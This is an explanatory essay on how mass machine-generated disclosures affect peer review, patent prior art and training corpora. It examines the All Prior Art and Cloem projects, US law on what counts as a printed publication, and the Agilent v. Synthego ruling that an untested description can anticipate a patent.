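# Mass machine-generated disclosures and their effect on patent prior art, scientific literature and AI training data

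## How sheer volume can damage a shared store of knowledge

Mass machine-generated disclosure is the use of software to publish invention descriptions, research papers or datasets in numbers too large for people to check one by one. Some of this material is fraudulent, but much is honest work, and some is valuable. This practice matters because patent offices, scientists and the companies that train AI models all draw on public stores of knowledge that almost anyone can add to, while fairly few people sort the good additions from the bad.

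Scholars call such a store a knowledge commons, meaning that many people use it and add to it and no single user controls it. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) describes a commons as a resource that a group of people shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off. Older examples include the fisheries, forests and irrigation canals that Ostrom studied.

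When one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it. Hess and Ostrom call this property subtractability. Knowledge has hardly any of it, since a thousand people can read a proof without changing it. Levine's chapter in their book quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". The "tragedy of the commons", the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders who share an open pasture will graze it to ruin, therefore does not apply to reading.

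Checking papers uses up reviewers' time, and an hour spent on one paper can't be spent on another. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, classify goods by how hard it is to keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Where exclusion is hard and use leaves less for others, as with an irrigation system, they expect congestion, overuse and pollution unless someone sets and enforces limits. Reviewers' time fits that description well. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) applies the idea to journals: publishing earns tenure and promotion, reviewing earns almost nothing, and people who submit weak papers don't bear the burden of reviewing them.

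Ostrom found in her fieldwork that long-lived commons tend to have clear boundaries, members who monitor one another and sanctions that start small and grow. Hess and Ostrom leave open whether principles drawn from small, homogeneous groups carry over to something as large as knowledge. The astronomer Peter Williams thinks at least one element does. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), he argues that every successful knowledge commons has an "integration" step, such as academic peer review, at which someone accepts or rejects each contribution.

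### Three stores

Prior art is everything public before a patent application's filing date, and examiners judge the invention's novelty against it. Anyone who publishes adds to it, patent applicants most of all. China Daily's *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025) reports the World Intellectual Property Organization's count of 3.7 million applications worldwide in 2024, up 4.9% in a year. Nobody has to check a disclosure before it becomes prior art. An examiner looks at it if a search turns it up, and a court does if the parties to a lawsuit argue over it. Inventors rely on prior art when they decide whether to file, and companies do when they attack a rival's patent.

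Researchers add to the scientific literature. Journal editors and mostly unpaid reviewers check papers before publication. Preprint servers post papers before peer review, with much lighter checks. Other scientists, doctors, engineers and patent examiners rely on this literature.

A training corpus is the collection of text or other data from which an AI model learns. Anyone who writes on the open web may be adding to one, usually without intending to. Developers filter the material with software because there is too much for staff to read. Williams notes that competing companies reuse the same basic collections, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a flaw in one collection can reach many models and their users. Material also passes between the stores. A preprint becomes prior art on the day it appears, and a web crawler may copy it into a corpus soon after.

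### Cheap to produce, slow to check

Producing a plausible research paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers from being written. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that AI has weakened this rough filter without making papers comparably easier to check. An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to verify the argument has to reconstruct it. On Ma's account, filtering works only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can supply.

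Journals and preprint servers are receiving many more papers. According to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, those to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% to 3.1 million, and those to arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science, rose from 248,823 to 284,486. By comparison, scientific output grew by roughly 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. The recent totals do not show how much of the growth is due to AI, but the paper also cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24 to 89% more manuscripts, depending on field and background.

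Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a small model to show what happens when papers multiply but the time for checking them stays fixed. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. Checking a paper takes a set amount of attention and the field has a fixed supply, so the number of papers checked stops rising however many appear. In an example where trusting a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and trusting an incorrect one is worth −2, readers with time to spare check everything. As writing takes less effort and attention becomes scarcer, they ignore unknown authors, trust famous ones and check a shrinking group in between. In the limit where writing takes no effort, this middle group disappears, and readers trust every author with a reputation above two thirds and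 ignore everyone below. Kuhle cites some evidence that reputation affects real judgements. In an experiment with a single manuscript, 23% of referees recommended rejection when it carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, and 65% when it carried only that of the junior co-author.

The editor in Achim's model is more skilled but still cannot see quality directly. Editors therefore rely on a paper's scope, because ambitious work is harder for weak researchers than for strong ones. When papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate ambition. The editor can respond by demanding still broader papers, but those take longer to check. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If editors could observe quality, easier production would not reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. The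 model holds the number of researchers fixed, so the harm comes from easier production combined with hidden quality, not from a growing number of submissions.

The same gap appears outside science. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how computing power lowers the cost of automating work, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying it. It predicts that people will use unverified output.

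### Four kinds of damage

The plainest way that volume does damage is through congestion, when the people who check submissions fall behind. According to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the backlog of unexamined US patent applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025. By August 2026 the patent office had cut it to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11%. The office reduced the backlog partly by requiring examiners to review more applications and by giving them less training. People GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union, warned that quality could suffer. GAO attributes the slow progress to staff losses and does not blame machine-written filings, but the case shows how a backlog can strain examiners whatever its cause.

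Contamination happens when unsound items get into the store and people rely on them. Ma calls it epistemic pollution and includes careless, low-effort work along with fraud. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) roughly estimates the stock of false findings in circulation as the rate of publication times the false content of the average item times the average time such content survives. If the first two double and the third stays the same, the stock quadruples. False items can also support one another. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns that machine-written surveys, articles that summarise a field, may begin to cite each other and push better work out of sight, though no measurements support this forecast yet.

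Kuhle considers a reader who asks an AI system for the majority view of a literature in which independent papers are right 80% of the time and the rest copy one AI model's answer. If that answer is wrong, the majority view is also wrong once copied papers make up more than 37.5% of the total, however many independent papers exist.

Unlike the other mechanisms, pre-emption requires nothing false. A patent office refuses a claim to something already public, so software that publishes enough descriptions might prevent later inventors from patenting what it describes. How complete and workable such a description must be is a question of patent law. Whether the effect counts as damage depends on one's view of patents. Hess and Ostrom list enclosure, the conversion of shared knowledge into private property, among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, and a company that makes a defensive publication,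 disclosing an invention so that nobody can patent it, is resisting enclosure. But an inventor who paid for experiments loses out if the result can't be patented because an unread, untested paragraph had already described it.

Withdrawal means people stop contributing or checking. In Achim's model, reviewers offer time in proportion to how much science they expect their reviewing to establish, so they offer less once weaker work takes up more of their attention. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) reaches a harsher result, in which a journal's endorsement loses value as the journal endorses more junk, and participation collapses suddenly past a threshold.

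There is less measured evidence of volunteers withdrawing than these models might suggest. Achim cites eight years of data from a large submission system, in which reviewers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers were accepting at least as many as before. This looks more like congestion than withdrawal. Williams calls the effect on the enthusiasm of volunteer open-source maintainers and editors "dire" but gives no figures.

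### The same filter, a bigger pile

Contamination can grow even if the checkers never get worse. Suppose a store receives 10,000 sound items, and its filter passes 95% of sound items and 5% of unsound ones. The filter always lets through 9,500 sound items, so precision, the share of passed items that are sound, falls as more unsound items arrive. The last two columns assume that checking takes one hour per item.

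| Unsound items that arrive | Unsound items that pass | Precision | Hours of checking | Hours per sound item admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 95% | 20,000 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | about 66% | 110,000 | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | about 16% | 1,010,000 | 106 |

The same thing happens in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results are false even when the test is good. To keep precision at 95% in the bottom row, the filter would have to pass only one in 2,000 unsound items instead of one in 20.

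At 2,000 working hours a year, the workload in the first row needs 10 full-time checkers, the second 55 and the third 505. Few stores can hire that many. If the original ten stay on and take items at random from the largest pile, they will check 20,000 of the 1,010,000 in a year. About 198 of those will be sound, and 188 of the sound ones will pass, along with some 990 unsound ones. The store used to gain 9,500 sound items a year and now gains 188, so congestion has done more harm than contamination.

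Real filters can be far worse than this one. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents, in which referees who read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so 5 flawed drafts and 6 corrected ones got through. If flawed drafts outnumbered sound ones ten to one, screening at those rates would raise the share of sound drafts only from about 9% to about 11%. Sixteen drafts is a tiny sample, so these rates are rough.

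### The case for abundance

More disclosure is normally good. Hess and Ostrom write that "the more quality information, the greater the public good". Knowledge also accumulates, so an item that looks useless today may matter later. Williams regards the AI industry's use of the commons as theft but grants that AI has given something back, including many new mathematical results. Size by itself also does less harm than the table might suggest, because people search a store rather than read all of it, and a worthless paper that no search returns does not affect those who never read it.

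Checking can also get easier. In Kuhle's model, if AI reduces the attention needed for a check faster than it reduces the effort of writing, the results reverse, and readers again check both unknown and famous authors. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes using AI to produce evidence for reviewers, reserving their full attention for submissions that pass automated checks, and auditing a random sample of accepted papers to deter fabrication. In the worked example, if software ran the filter without using human time and people spent an hour on each item that passed, the largest pile would need 59,500 hours of human work instead of 1,010,000. A second filter with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first, would raise precision from 16% to 78%.

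The weak point there is that different models' errors may not be independent. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Ma adds that paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated or very weak papers, will keep using whatever cheap tools get past the filter, however good the best AI becomes.

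Patent offices supply the most concrete evidence for the optimists. The US patent office announced in April that its first decisions on applications had outnumbered new filings within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade, and that it had met its statutory quality targets (USPTO, 2026). It also reported that its backlog of design applications, which cover a product's appearance, had fallen from 86,453 in January 2025 to 62,166, and that examiners were using the search tool DesignVision in every search (*Strong progress continues on design patent examination*, 2026). Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that AI agents could shorten review to one year (Graham, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from AI, because the office also raised workloads and hired examiners over the same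 period.

Better checking tools help least with work that is sound but unimportant. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed submissions from valid but marginal ones, which correctness checks cannot filter out. They cite a twelve-week experiment with 936 AI agents, which turned out the same number of studies, along with the code and data behind them. Recent preprints by people beat the agents' work on novelty and significance when the comparison was blinded, but the agents' experiments scored as more rigorous. Someone still has to decide which of the 936 deserve attention. Bichler and Gopal argue that a journal's value lies in having people who are accountable for that judgement, and they do not assume that people judge better than AI.

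## All Prior Art: invention descriptions assembled by software

Patents are expensive, so companies leave many of their smaller inventions unpatented. If they also keep those inventions secret, a rival may patent the same thing and charge them for using it. Defensive publication removes that danger by adding the invention to the prior art. It can also prevent "picket-fencing", which Poynder describes as patenting small improvements around a competitor's patent until the competitor has to license the original technology on favourable terms.

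IBM ran the best-known programme of defensive publication. Its Technical Disclosure Bulletin appeared from 1958 to 1998, and the US examiners' manual, quoted in BlueIron IP's *How are IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletins used in patent examination?*, lists it among the holdings of the patent office's libraries. Live in the Future's *107,000 AI-Generated Paragraphs Are Trying to Kill Patent Trolls* (2026) puts the Bulletin's output at about 150,000 disclosures, cited more than 48,000 times by US patents, and estimates that each disclosure took hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of engineers' time. IBM kept publishing after the Bulletin closed. IT Jungle (2009) reported that the company planned to publish about 3,000 inventions that year, 50% more than in any earlier year. But the Bulletin's total averages 3,750 a year, so the two figures probably count different things.

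IBM said it published partly to protect its inventors from infringement claims and partly to improve patent examination. *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement* (2014) found that IBM also disclosed more when antitrust enforcement was stronger and when settlements with the government limited its patent protection.

Companies without a journal of their own could pay to publish in someone else's. Research Disclosure has offered this service since 1960, and Poynder counted more than 1,000 client companies and about 400 disclosures a month. Web services such as IP.com entered the same business. The US patent office also once let applicants give up their right to a patent and have an abstract of the application published instead. According to Patent Librarian's *U.S. Defensive Publications and Statutory Invention Registrations*, applicants chose this option for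 about 5,002 applications in twenty years.

All Prior Art started with the patent database and a program to recombine its text, whereas each of the publications described above came from an engineer with a particular invention in mind.

### From patent text to new paragraphs

The artist and engineer Alexander Reben launched the website in 2016 and explained its method to Dellinger in *One man is trying to single-handedly create every patent imaginable*. The program picks random passages from US patent documents, including granted patents and published applications. It removes references to figures and other leftovers, joins the rest into a paragraph and saves it with a time stamp and a unique identifier. According to Slashdot's *Website Attempts To Generate Every Possible Patentable Invention*, Reben released the paragraphs in files of 10,000 under a Creative Commons licence, which permits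 reuse.

Reben expected most of the output to be nonsense. The project's description, All Prior Art, argues that a paragraph costs almost nothing to generate and publish, so publishing millions raises the chance that a few will count as prior art.

All Prior Art held 1,660,000 texts by 11 April 2016, according to Boing Boing's *A project to algorithmically generate all "prior art"* (2016), and more than 570 million by March 2022, according to Schneider's *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (2022). Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art* puts its output at about 36,000 ideas a minute. At that rate the program would have written 570 million texts in 11 days, so it must have been idle or much slower for most of the six years. Live in the Future gives a total of about 107,000 paragraphs for 2026, which can't be the whole output because the site already held more than that in April 2016.

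One text that Schneider reproduces opens with a wearable device whose battery sits in a detachable strap. It then describes the memory of a test device, software that looks up objects, and a composition that "may be applied to soil to control a population of a deleterious organism". It ends with instructions for crimping a battery case.

A skilled reader might be able to build the strap. But the program appears to have copied that sentence from a patent document that was already public, so the new text adds nothing on that point. Only the combination is new, and the text doesn't explain how a watch strap, a soil treatment and a battery case fit together. Yordy (2021) explains in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* that an earlier document anticipates a patent claim only if it discloses every element "arranged as in the claim". A string of unrelated sentences will rarely do that.

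Readers have given the site's texts middling marks. For *Automated Generation of Timestamped Patent Abstracts at Scale to Outsmart Patent-Trolls*, Hamborg, Elmaghraby and colleagues (2017) asked ten computer science students to rate nine abstracts from 1 to 6, without telling them that software had written some of them. The three real abstracts averaged 3.34 and the three from All Prior Art 2.62. Three from the team's own generator, which takes a real abstract and swaps its nouns and verbs for words of similar frequency in the same field, averaged 2.78. The gap between real and recombined text was widest for readability, at 4.35 against 3.07. The study used few abstracts and its raters were not patent specialists, so it is weak evidence of the texts' legal value. The low marks for real abstracts suggest that the students found those hard to follow too.

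Hamborg and colleagues also noticed that All Prior Art dates its own texts, and no independent service confirms the dates. Anyone who wants to use a text against a patent has to prove that it was public before the filing date, so the team's generator records its output on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter.

### Cloem's variations on a claim

*Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence* (Hattenbach and Glucoft, 2015) describes a more focused service sold by a company called Cloem. A client supplies a patent claim, one of the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers, and the software produces tens of thousands of variants by substituting words. It may replace a term with a narrower one ("screw" for "fastener"), the name of a part ("blade" for "fan") or an opposite. The client can publish variants of its own claims or a competitor's,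 so that competitors can't patent improvements to the inventions they cover. It can also search the variants for new ideas to patent.

Hamborg and colleagues judged Cloem's text to make more sense than All Prior Art's. Many of Cloem's variants are still nonsense, however, and they are bare claims that don't explain how to make anything. Cloem's advantage over Reben's program is that its variants are all close to a patent that somebody cares about.

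### How much ground the texts cover

If an invention combines five elements chosen from 10,000, there are about 8 × 10^17 possible combinations (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996 ÷ 120). If each of the 570 million texts described a different combination, they would cover about one in 1.5 billion. Covering them all at 36,000 texts a minute would take about 44 million years. Reben told Dellinger that publishing all prior art was a "practical impossibility".

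Patent claims are often broad, though, which improves the odds. Yordy points out that a claim may cover thousands or millions of versions of an invention, and that an earlier description of any one of them defeats the claim as written. If each of the five elements were a general term such as "fastener", which fits 100 of the 10,000 elements, the claim would cover 100^5, or ten billion, combinations. Among 570 million texts that each named five elements at random, about seven would name a combination the claim covers. The applicant could usually respond by narrowing the claim, so the likely result would be weaker patents and few inventions shut out altogether. Even those seven texts would have to describe the elements in the right arrangement, which All Prior Art's paragraphs seldom do.

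Language models change this calculation because they don't have to search the whole space of possible inventions. An operator can name a competitor's product and ask for variations on it, each with an explanation of how the parts connect. Reben made a similar point in 2016, when he told Dellinger that a company with more computing power could cover much of a narrow subject such as shoes.

A field with only 50 relevant elements has 2,118,760 possible combinations of five. Live in the Future estimates that a detailed disclosure would cost less than $0.10 in model use, so describing every combination would cost at most about $212,000. It proposes combining 500 machine-learning techniques with 200 industries and 50 ways of deploying software, which would produce five million disclosures for $500,000. It assumes that one in ten would be detailed enough to count as prior art, but concedes that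 nobody has tested this. Even at one in a hundred, the plan would yield 50,000 usable references, about as many as the citations IBM's Bulletin received over decades.

The attorney Damien Riehl and Mike Bommarito, who co-founded a legal data company, have already built a similar tool, All the Patents, according to its *About* page. Their software splits patents into individual claims, uses a language model to represent each claim's meaning as a list of numbers, groups similar claims, and then combines them. The site, which lists related talks from 2024, advertises "every possible combination" of existing claims. This can't be meant literally, since ten million claims would form about 50 trillion pairs. According to the site, the software uses the language model to sort the claims, so a reader of a combined text may still have to work out how the two halves fit together.

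*Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards* (Villasenor, 2024) describes how a company could also use mass publication to get patents for itself. US law lets inventors file an application up to a year after their own public disclosure. A company could train a model on the patents and papers of one field, publish an enormous database of generated inventions, and spend the following months searching it for anything valuable. It would then apply for patents on the best finds, while the database stopped everyone else from patenting them. The plan is less attractive abroad, where a company's own publication can count against its patent applications. It also works only if the database counts as prior art.

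### What counts as a printed publication

Under US law, an invention can't be patented if it was "described in a printed publication" before the filing date, and courts apply those words to web pages as well as paper. The test is whether interested people with ordinary skill in the field could have found the document using reasonable diligence, even if nobody did. A single thesis in one German library met this test in In re Hall (1986) because the library had catalogued it. In In re Cronyn (1989), student theses failed because the index listed them by author and title, which did not help a reader searching by subject.

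In re Klopfenstein (2004) concerned material on public display. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, considered how long the material was displayed, how expert its audience was, whether the presenters could reasonably expect nobody to copy it, and how easy it would have been to copy.

In Blue Calypso v. Groupon (2016), Groupon tried to invalidate several patents with a report that a graduate student had posted on a University of Maryland web page. The Federal Circuit said that Groupon could establish that the report was publicly accessible, and so counted as prior art, by showing either that a search engine would have led people to it or that the site was "a prominent forum" for that technology. Groupon showed neither, so the report did not count. In Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions (2012), the court had accepted an article on electronic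 voting that no search engine had indexed, because people in the field knew the site that carried it, Risks Digest.

If text files each hold 10,000 generated paragraphs and no search engine has indexed them, no query would lead anyone to a given paragraph. Engineers don't visit the site to keep up with their field either, so under Blue Calypso the paragraphs are not printed publications. The Klopfenstein factors are more favourable, since the files stay online for years and the licence invites copying, but Yordy doubts that a reader could learn anything from nonsense. The order of the paragraphs doesn't help either. One volume of All Prior Art places a piston assembly next to a display device and a way of cleaning diesel exhaust.

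All Prior Art has a somewhat better case than that, because Yordy found that search engines do index its texts. In In re Lister (2009), the Federal Circuit accepted databases that people could search by keyword. Yordy still thinks a court would probably reject the existing texts, since nobody using reasonable diligence would search through so much rubbish, and Hattenbach and Glucoft have similar doubts. Schneider, however, argues that the texts meet every requirement for prior art. They disagree about how much searching is reasonable, and Blue Calypso did not settle how easy a document must be to find.

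### Whether machine text should count

Hattenbach and Glucoft propose that courts look at the quality of the whole collection and ask whether skilled people would turn to it, instead of applying a blanket rule. The idea comes from obviousness law, under which a document from an unrelated field doesn't count against an inventor unless it bears on the problem the inventor was trying to solve. On this approach, a small set of sensible variants could be prior art while millions of jumbled paragraphs would not, which would also reward companies for writing better software.

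Villasenor would exclude mass-generated databases from prior art altogether when no human has understood their contents. Villasenor reads Cronyn to mean that an index must be useful in practice, so a text that only an extremely specific query would find is not properly indexed. Villasenor also takes a prominent forum to be a place where people publish good-faith efforts to advance their field, which a site full of nonsense is not. The deepest objection is that the imaginary skilled person patent law uses as its standard knows what people in the field know, so it makes no sense to credit that person with "art" that no human has ever recognised as meaningful.

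Villasenor also lays out the best replies. In Blue Calypso the court faulted Groupon for having no evidence that a search "using any combination of search words" would have found the report, which suggests that one successful query is enough, even an odd one. A publisher could supply the proof in advance by posting a table of queries that lead to each text. The law already assumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, which no real engineer does, so adding a database to that person's knowledge is a small extension. Search tools also keep improving, so a text that was practically impossible to find in one year may be easy to find a few years later.

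That last reply has grown stronger since the article appeared because AI tools can now search by meaning, so an inventor no longer has to guess the exact words of a buried paragraph. This weakens much of the argument about indexing, and more now depends on the claim that prior art needs a human mind behind it. The statute offers little support for that claim. As Schneider notes, nothing in the Patent Act requires prior art to come from people. Villasenor has a stronger argument from another phrase in the statute, "otherwise available to the public", which Congress added in 2011. If it covered everything ever posted online, even a page that stayed up for an hour would be prior art, which Congress can't have intended.

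Yordy would fill the gap by extending patent law's long-standing requirement of conception to prior art. Conception means that an inventor has formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. A journal article would meet this requirement automatically, since its author and editors understood it. A generated text would count as prior art only with evidence that someone had read it and recognised the invention, or that the AI itself had done so, for example by running simulated tests. Yordy would also end the presumption that generated texts describe their inventions well enough for a skilled person to make them.

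The proposal would disqualify All Prior Art's texts, but it would be harder to apply to what language models write now. An examiner would have to find out who wrote or read each anonymous web page. Yordy would treat any text that can't be traced to a person as machine-made, which would also disqualify useful posts by anonymous engineers. And if simulated tests count as recognition, a company could have its software run them on every text it publishes.

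### The case for blocking patents

Reben wanted to stop "patent trolls", firms that make money by threatening lawsuits over patents on things they don't produce. Such firms brought 68% of the more than 3,000 US patent suits filed in the first half of 2015, according to figures Dellinger cites. Reben also argued that ideas a computer can generate lack human creativity and don't deserve patents, and described the project as an artwork meant to start a discussion among people able to change the system. All the Patents makes the more practical argument that if every trivial recombination is already public, patents will go only to inventors who contribute something new.

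Examiners can already reject trivial recombinations as obvious by combining several earlier documents, and the Supreme Court recognised in KSR v. Teleflex (2007) that nearly all inventions combine things already known. A database of combinations matters most when an examiner would otherwise have found the combination non-obvious, and in those cases the inventor may well deserve the patent. The activists' best answer is that examiners miss things, and that a single document showing the whole combination is easier to use than an argument built from several.

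Trolls also profit because fighting them is expensive, and more prior art does not lower that expense. Live in the Future puts a search for invalidating documents at $15,000 to $30,000 and a full challenge before the patent office's appeal board at $200,000 to $500,000. Millions more texts could make the search harder unless AI search keeps up. To be useful, the texts also have to be where examiners look. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016) that examiners tend to search narrow areas such as technical journals.

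When Schneider wrote in March 2022, no federal opinion had cited All Prior Art or its companion project All the Claims as prior art, though both had been running since 2016. Live in the Future reported in 2026 that no US court had yet ruled on whether AI-generated text can be prior art. Court opinions are limited evidence of the projects' effect, because only one or two percent of patents are ever litigated and an examiner could reject a claim based on a generated text without the matter reaching a judge.

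Generated disclosures also create burdens that don't depend on how a court rules. Crouch (2024), responding to the patent office's request for public comments on AI and prior art, was not troubled by machine authorship as long as the work advanced the field, but worried that a flood of mostly senseless publications would clog the system. He estimated that AI systems had produced more text in two years than all earlier human publications combined. Yordy describes who would bear the burden. Applicants search the prior art before they file, examiners search it again, and defendants search it when they are sued. All three would have to search more material even if no generated text ever defeated a claim.

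## Agilent v. Synthego: when an untested description defeats a patent

Most of All Prior Art's paragraphs would probably fail as prior art because few engineers would find them and hardly anyone could follow them. A clear description in a place where experts look is harder to dismiss, even if its author never tried what it describes. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled on such a description in a gene-editing dispute between Agilent Technologies and Synthego. Human researchers wrote the description, and AI played no part in the case. But the court's reasoning did not depend on who wrote the document, so the same rule applies to software-written text.

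### The patents and the earlier application

The CRISPR-Cas system cuts DNA at a chosen point. A short molecule called a guide RNA attaches to a Cas protein and steers it to a matching stretch of DNA, which the protein can then cut. Cells break down foreign RNA quickly, so chemists looked for ways to protect the guide while keeping it working. Agilent's scientists tested modified guides between 2012 and 2014, and the company obtained two patents that trace back to an application filed on 3 December 2014. The main claim of the older patent covers any synthetic guide that has a modified nucleotide (a building block of RNA) within five places of either end and can still attach to a Cas protein and take it to its target.

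Synthego sells modified guides too. After licensing talks failed, the companies sued each other in 2021, and in 2022 Synthego asked the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel every claim in both patents. Synthego relied mainly on an application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had filed on 20 August 2014 and later abandoned. In it, Pioneer proposed modifying CRISPR guides so that cells would break them down more slowly. It listed types of modification and some example sequences, but these were prophetic examples, which describe experiments that nobody has carried out.

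Agilent Technologies called the application "at best, a test plan" in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. By Agilent's count, the modifications proposed in the application could be combined in 6^39 (about 2 × 10^30) ways, and the application gave no method for choosing among them. Its only test results were for guides made of DNA, which did not work.

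### What the Board found

The Board ruled for Synthego in May 2023. Agilent's claims require a working guide, so the Board had to decide whether Pioneer had described one. Pioneer defined a "guide polynucleotide" as a molecule that can join a Cas protein and help it recognise its target, and it used the same term for its modified sequences. The Board accepted that as a description of working guides. It set aside the failed DNA test because the claims concern RNA.

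The Board then decided that a skilled person in December 2014 could have made such a guide without undue experimentation. Chemists had used the same modifications for decades to protect RNA in other settings. They could make a guide in about a day, and commercial machines could make dozens at once. Agilent's own scientists had tested about 250 modified guides, and only 7 showed no cutting activity. According to Synthego's *Brief in Opposition*, filed with the Supreme Court in February 2026, the Board took this as evidence that the field was predictable.

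The 97% success rate does not show what share of Pioneer's possibilities would work because, by Synthego's own account, Agilent picked out the most promising modifications before making the guides. Agilent also argued that Synthego had found only four sequences in the application that matched the claims. Two of the four had not worked in Agilent's tests. Nobody had tested the other two, which were 17 nucleotides long, against about 20 in a normal guide. Agilent submitted evidence that 17 was the minimum even for unmodified guides.

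The Board doubted Agilent's test results and did not think the length argument proved anything. It also noted that the claims don't require cutting. A guide that fails to cut may still attach to the protein and find the target, as Agilent's expert admitted. The Board found that Pioneer's application anticipated 54 of the 63 claims and that the other nine were obvious.

### One working version is enough

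The Federal Circuit upheld the Board on 11 June 2025. On questions of fact, such as what Pioneer's application disclosed, the judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's findings, so another panel of experts might reasonably have reached a different result. The decision's legal rules matter more for future cases than these findings do.

An earlier document anticipates a patent claim only if it is enabling, meaning that a skilled person could make the thing described without undue experimentation. In *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp.* (2025), Judge Prost held for a unanimous panel that the document has to enable only one version of what the claim covers.

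Patent owners face a stricter test. In Amgen v. Sanofi (2023), Amgen claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of a protein called PCSK9 and blocks its effect on cholesterol. The Supreme Court held that a patent must enable the full scope of its claims, and that Amgen's patents left other scientists to find most of the antibodies by trial and error. Agilent argued that Pioneer's application had the same defect. Prost replied that the strict test exists to stop patent owners from gaining a broader monopoly than they have taught the public to use, and that a document serving only as prior art gives nobody a monopoly.

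The earlier document doesn't have to include evidence that the thing works, either. That rule comes from Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham (2005), which concerned the use of the drug finasteride against prostate cancer. Rasmusson's early applications contained no data showing that the drug worked, so they could not support a patent on the treatment. The court held that they could still be used as prior art against a competitor's claims.

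An untested description does not always defeat a later patent. In Impax v. Aventis (2008), the Federal Circuit refused to treat an earlier patent as enabling because it named hundreds or thousands of compounds and several diseases, with only general advice on doses. Prost distinguished that case because Pioneer had set out particular sequences with the modifications in the right places, and because the chemistry was already familiar. The enormous number of combinations Agilent pointed to did not matter, since the question was how hard it would be to make a guide with the claimed features after reading Pioneer's application.

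*Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025), on Crouch's blog Patently-O, describes an "abandoned prophecy doctrine", under which untested predictions still count fully as prior art even when they repeatedly turn out to be wrong. That goes a little further than the findings, because the Board never accepted that the RNA guides Synthego relied on had failed. But the blog is right that Pioneer's application remained prior art even though Pioneer had abandoned it.

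### Who has to produce the evidence

US courts presume that an earlier publication is enabling, so Synthego first had to show only that Pioneer's application described everything in the claim. Agilent then had to give a reason to doubt that a chemist could make Pioneer's guides from that description. A serious argument is enough, and the Federal Circuit held in In re Morsa (2013) that patent applicants don't need sworn statements to make one. The challenger must then convince the tribunal that the publication is enabling, and before the Board the standard is "more likely than not".

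Synthego argued that the presumption shifts only the burden of production (the duty to bring forward evidence or argument), not the burden of persuasion (the duty to convince the tribunal). Agilent replied that this difference had disappeared in practice. The Board had written that the burden of persuasion never shifts to the patent owner, but it had also quoted an earlier decision under which the owner has the burden to "prove nonenablement". According to Agilent Technologies' *Reply Brief*, Synthego's original requests to the Board did not discuss enablement, so Synthego relied on the presumption alone for that part of its case until the later stages.

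The presumption dates from 1980, when an appeals court let patent examiners assume that an earlier patent worked unless the applicant showed otherwise. In 2003 the Federal Circuit extended it to lawsuits over granted patents, reasoning that courts should not have to hold a "mini-trial" on every earlier patent that a defendant cites. The court extended it to other printed publications in 2012.

It is unclear how much the presumption helped Synthego. Crouch's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* reports that when a Federal Circuit judge asked about the abandoned application, Synthego's lawyer, Edward Reines, said that the presumption "gets us 90% of where we need to go". Reines later told the Supreme Court in a brief that the Board had mentioned the presumption only in passing. The Board made detailed findings of its own, so Synthego might well have won without the presumption.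 A challenger with a weaker document would depend on it more.

Agilent asked the Supreme Court to end the presumption for printed publications cited against granted patents, and to overturn or narrow the rule that proof of efficacy is unnecessary. The Court asked Synthego to respond, which it does for only a small share of petitions, but declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026 (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling*, 2026). Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. Synthego had pointed out that Agilent never challenged the presumption in the Federal Circuit, conceded there that a text without test data can be enabling, and did not ask the full court to rehear the case. Another company that raises these challenges earlier in its case could still get an answer.

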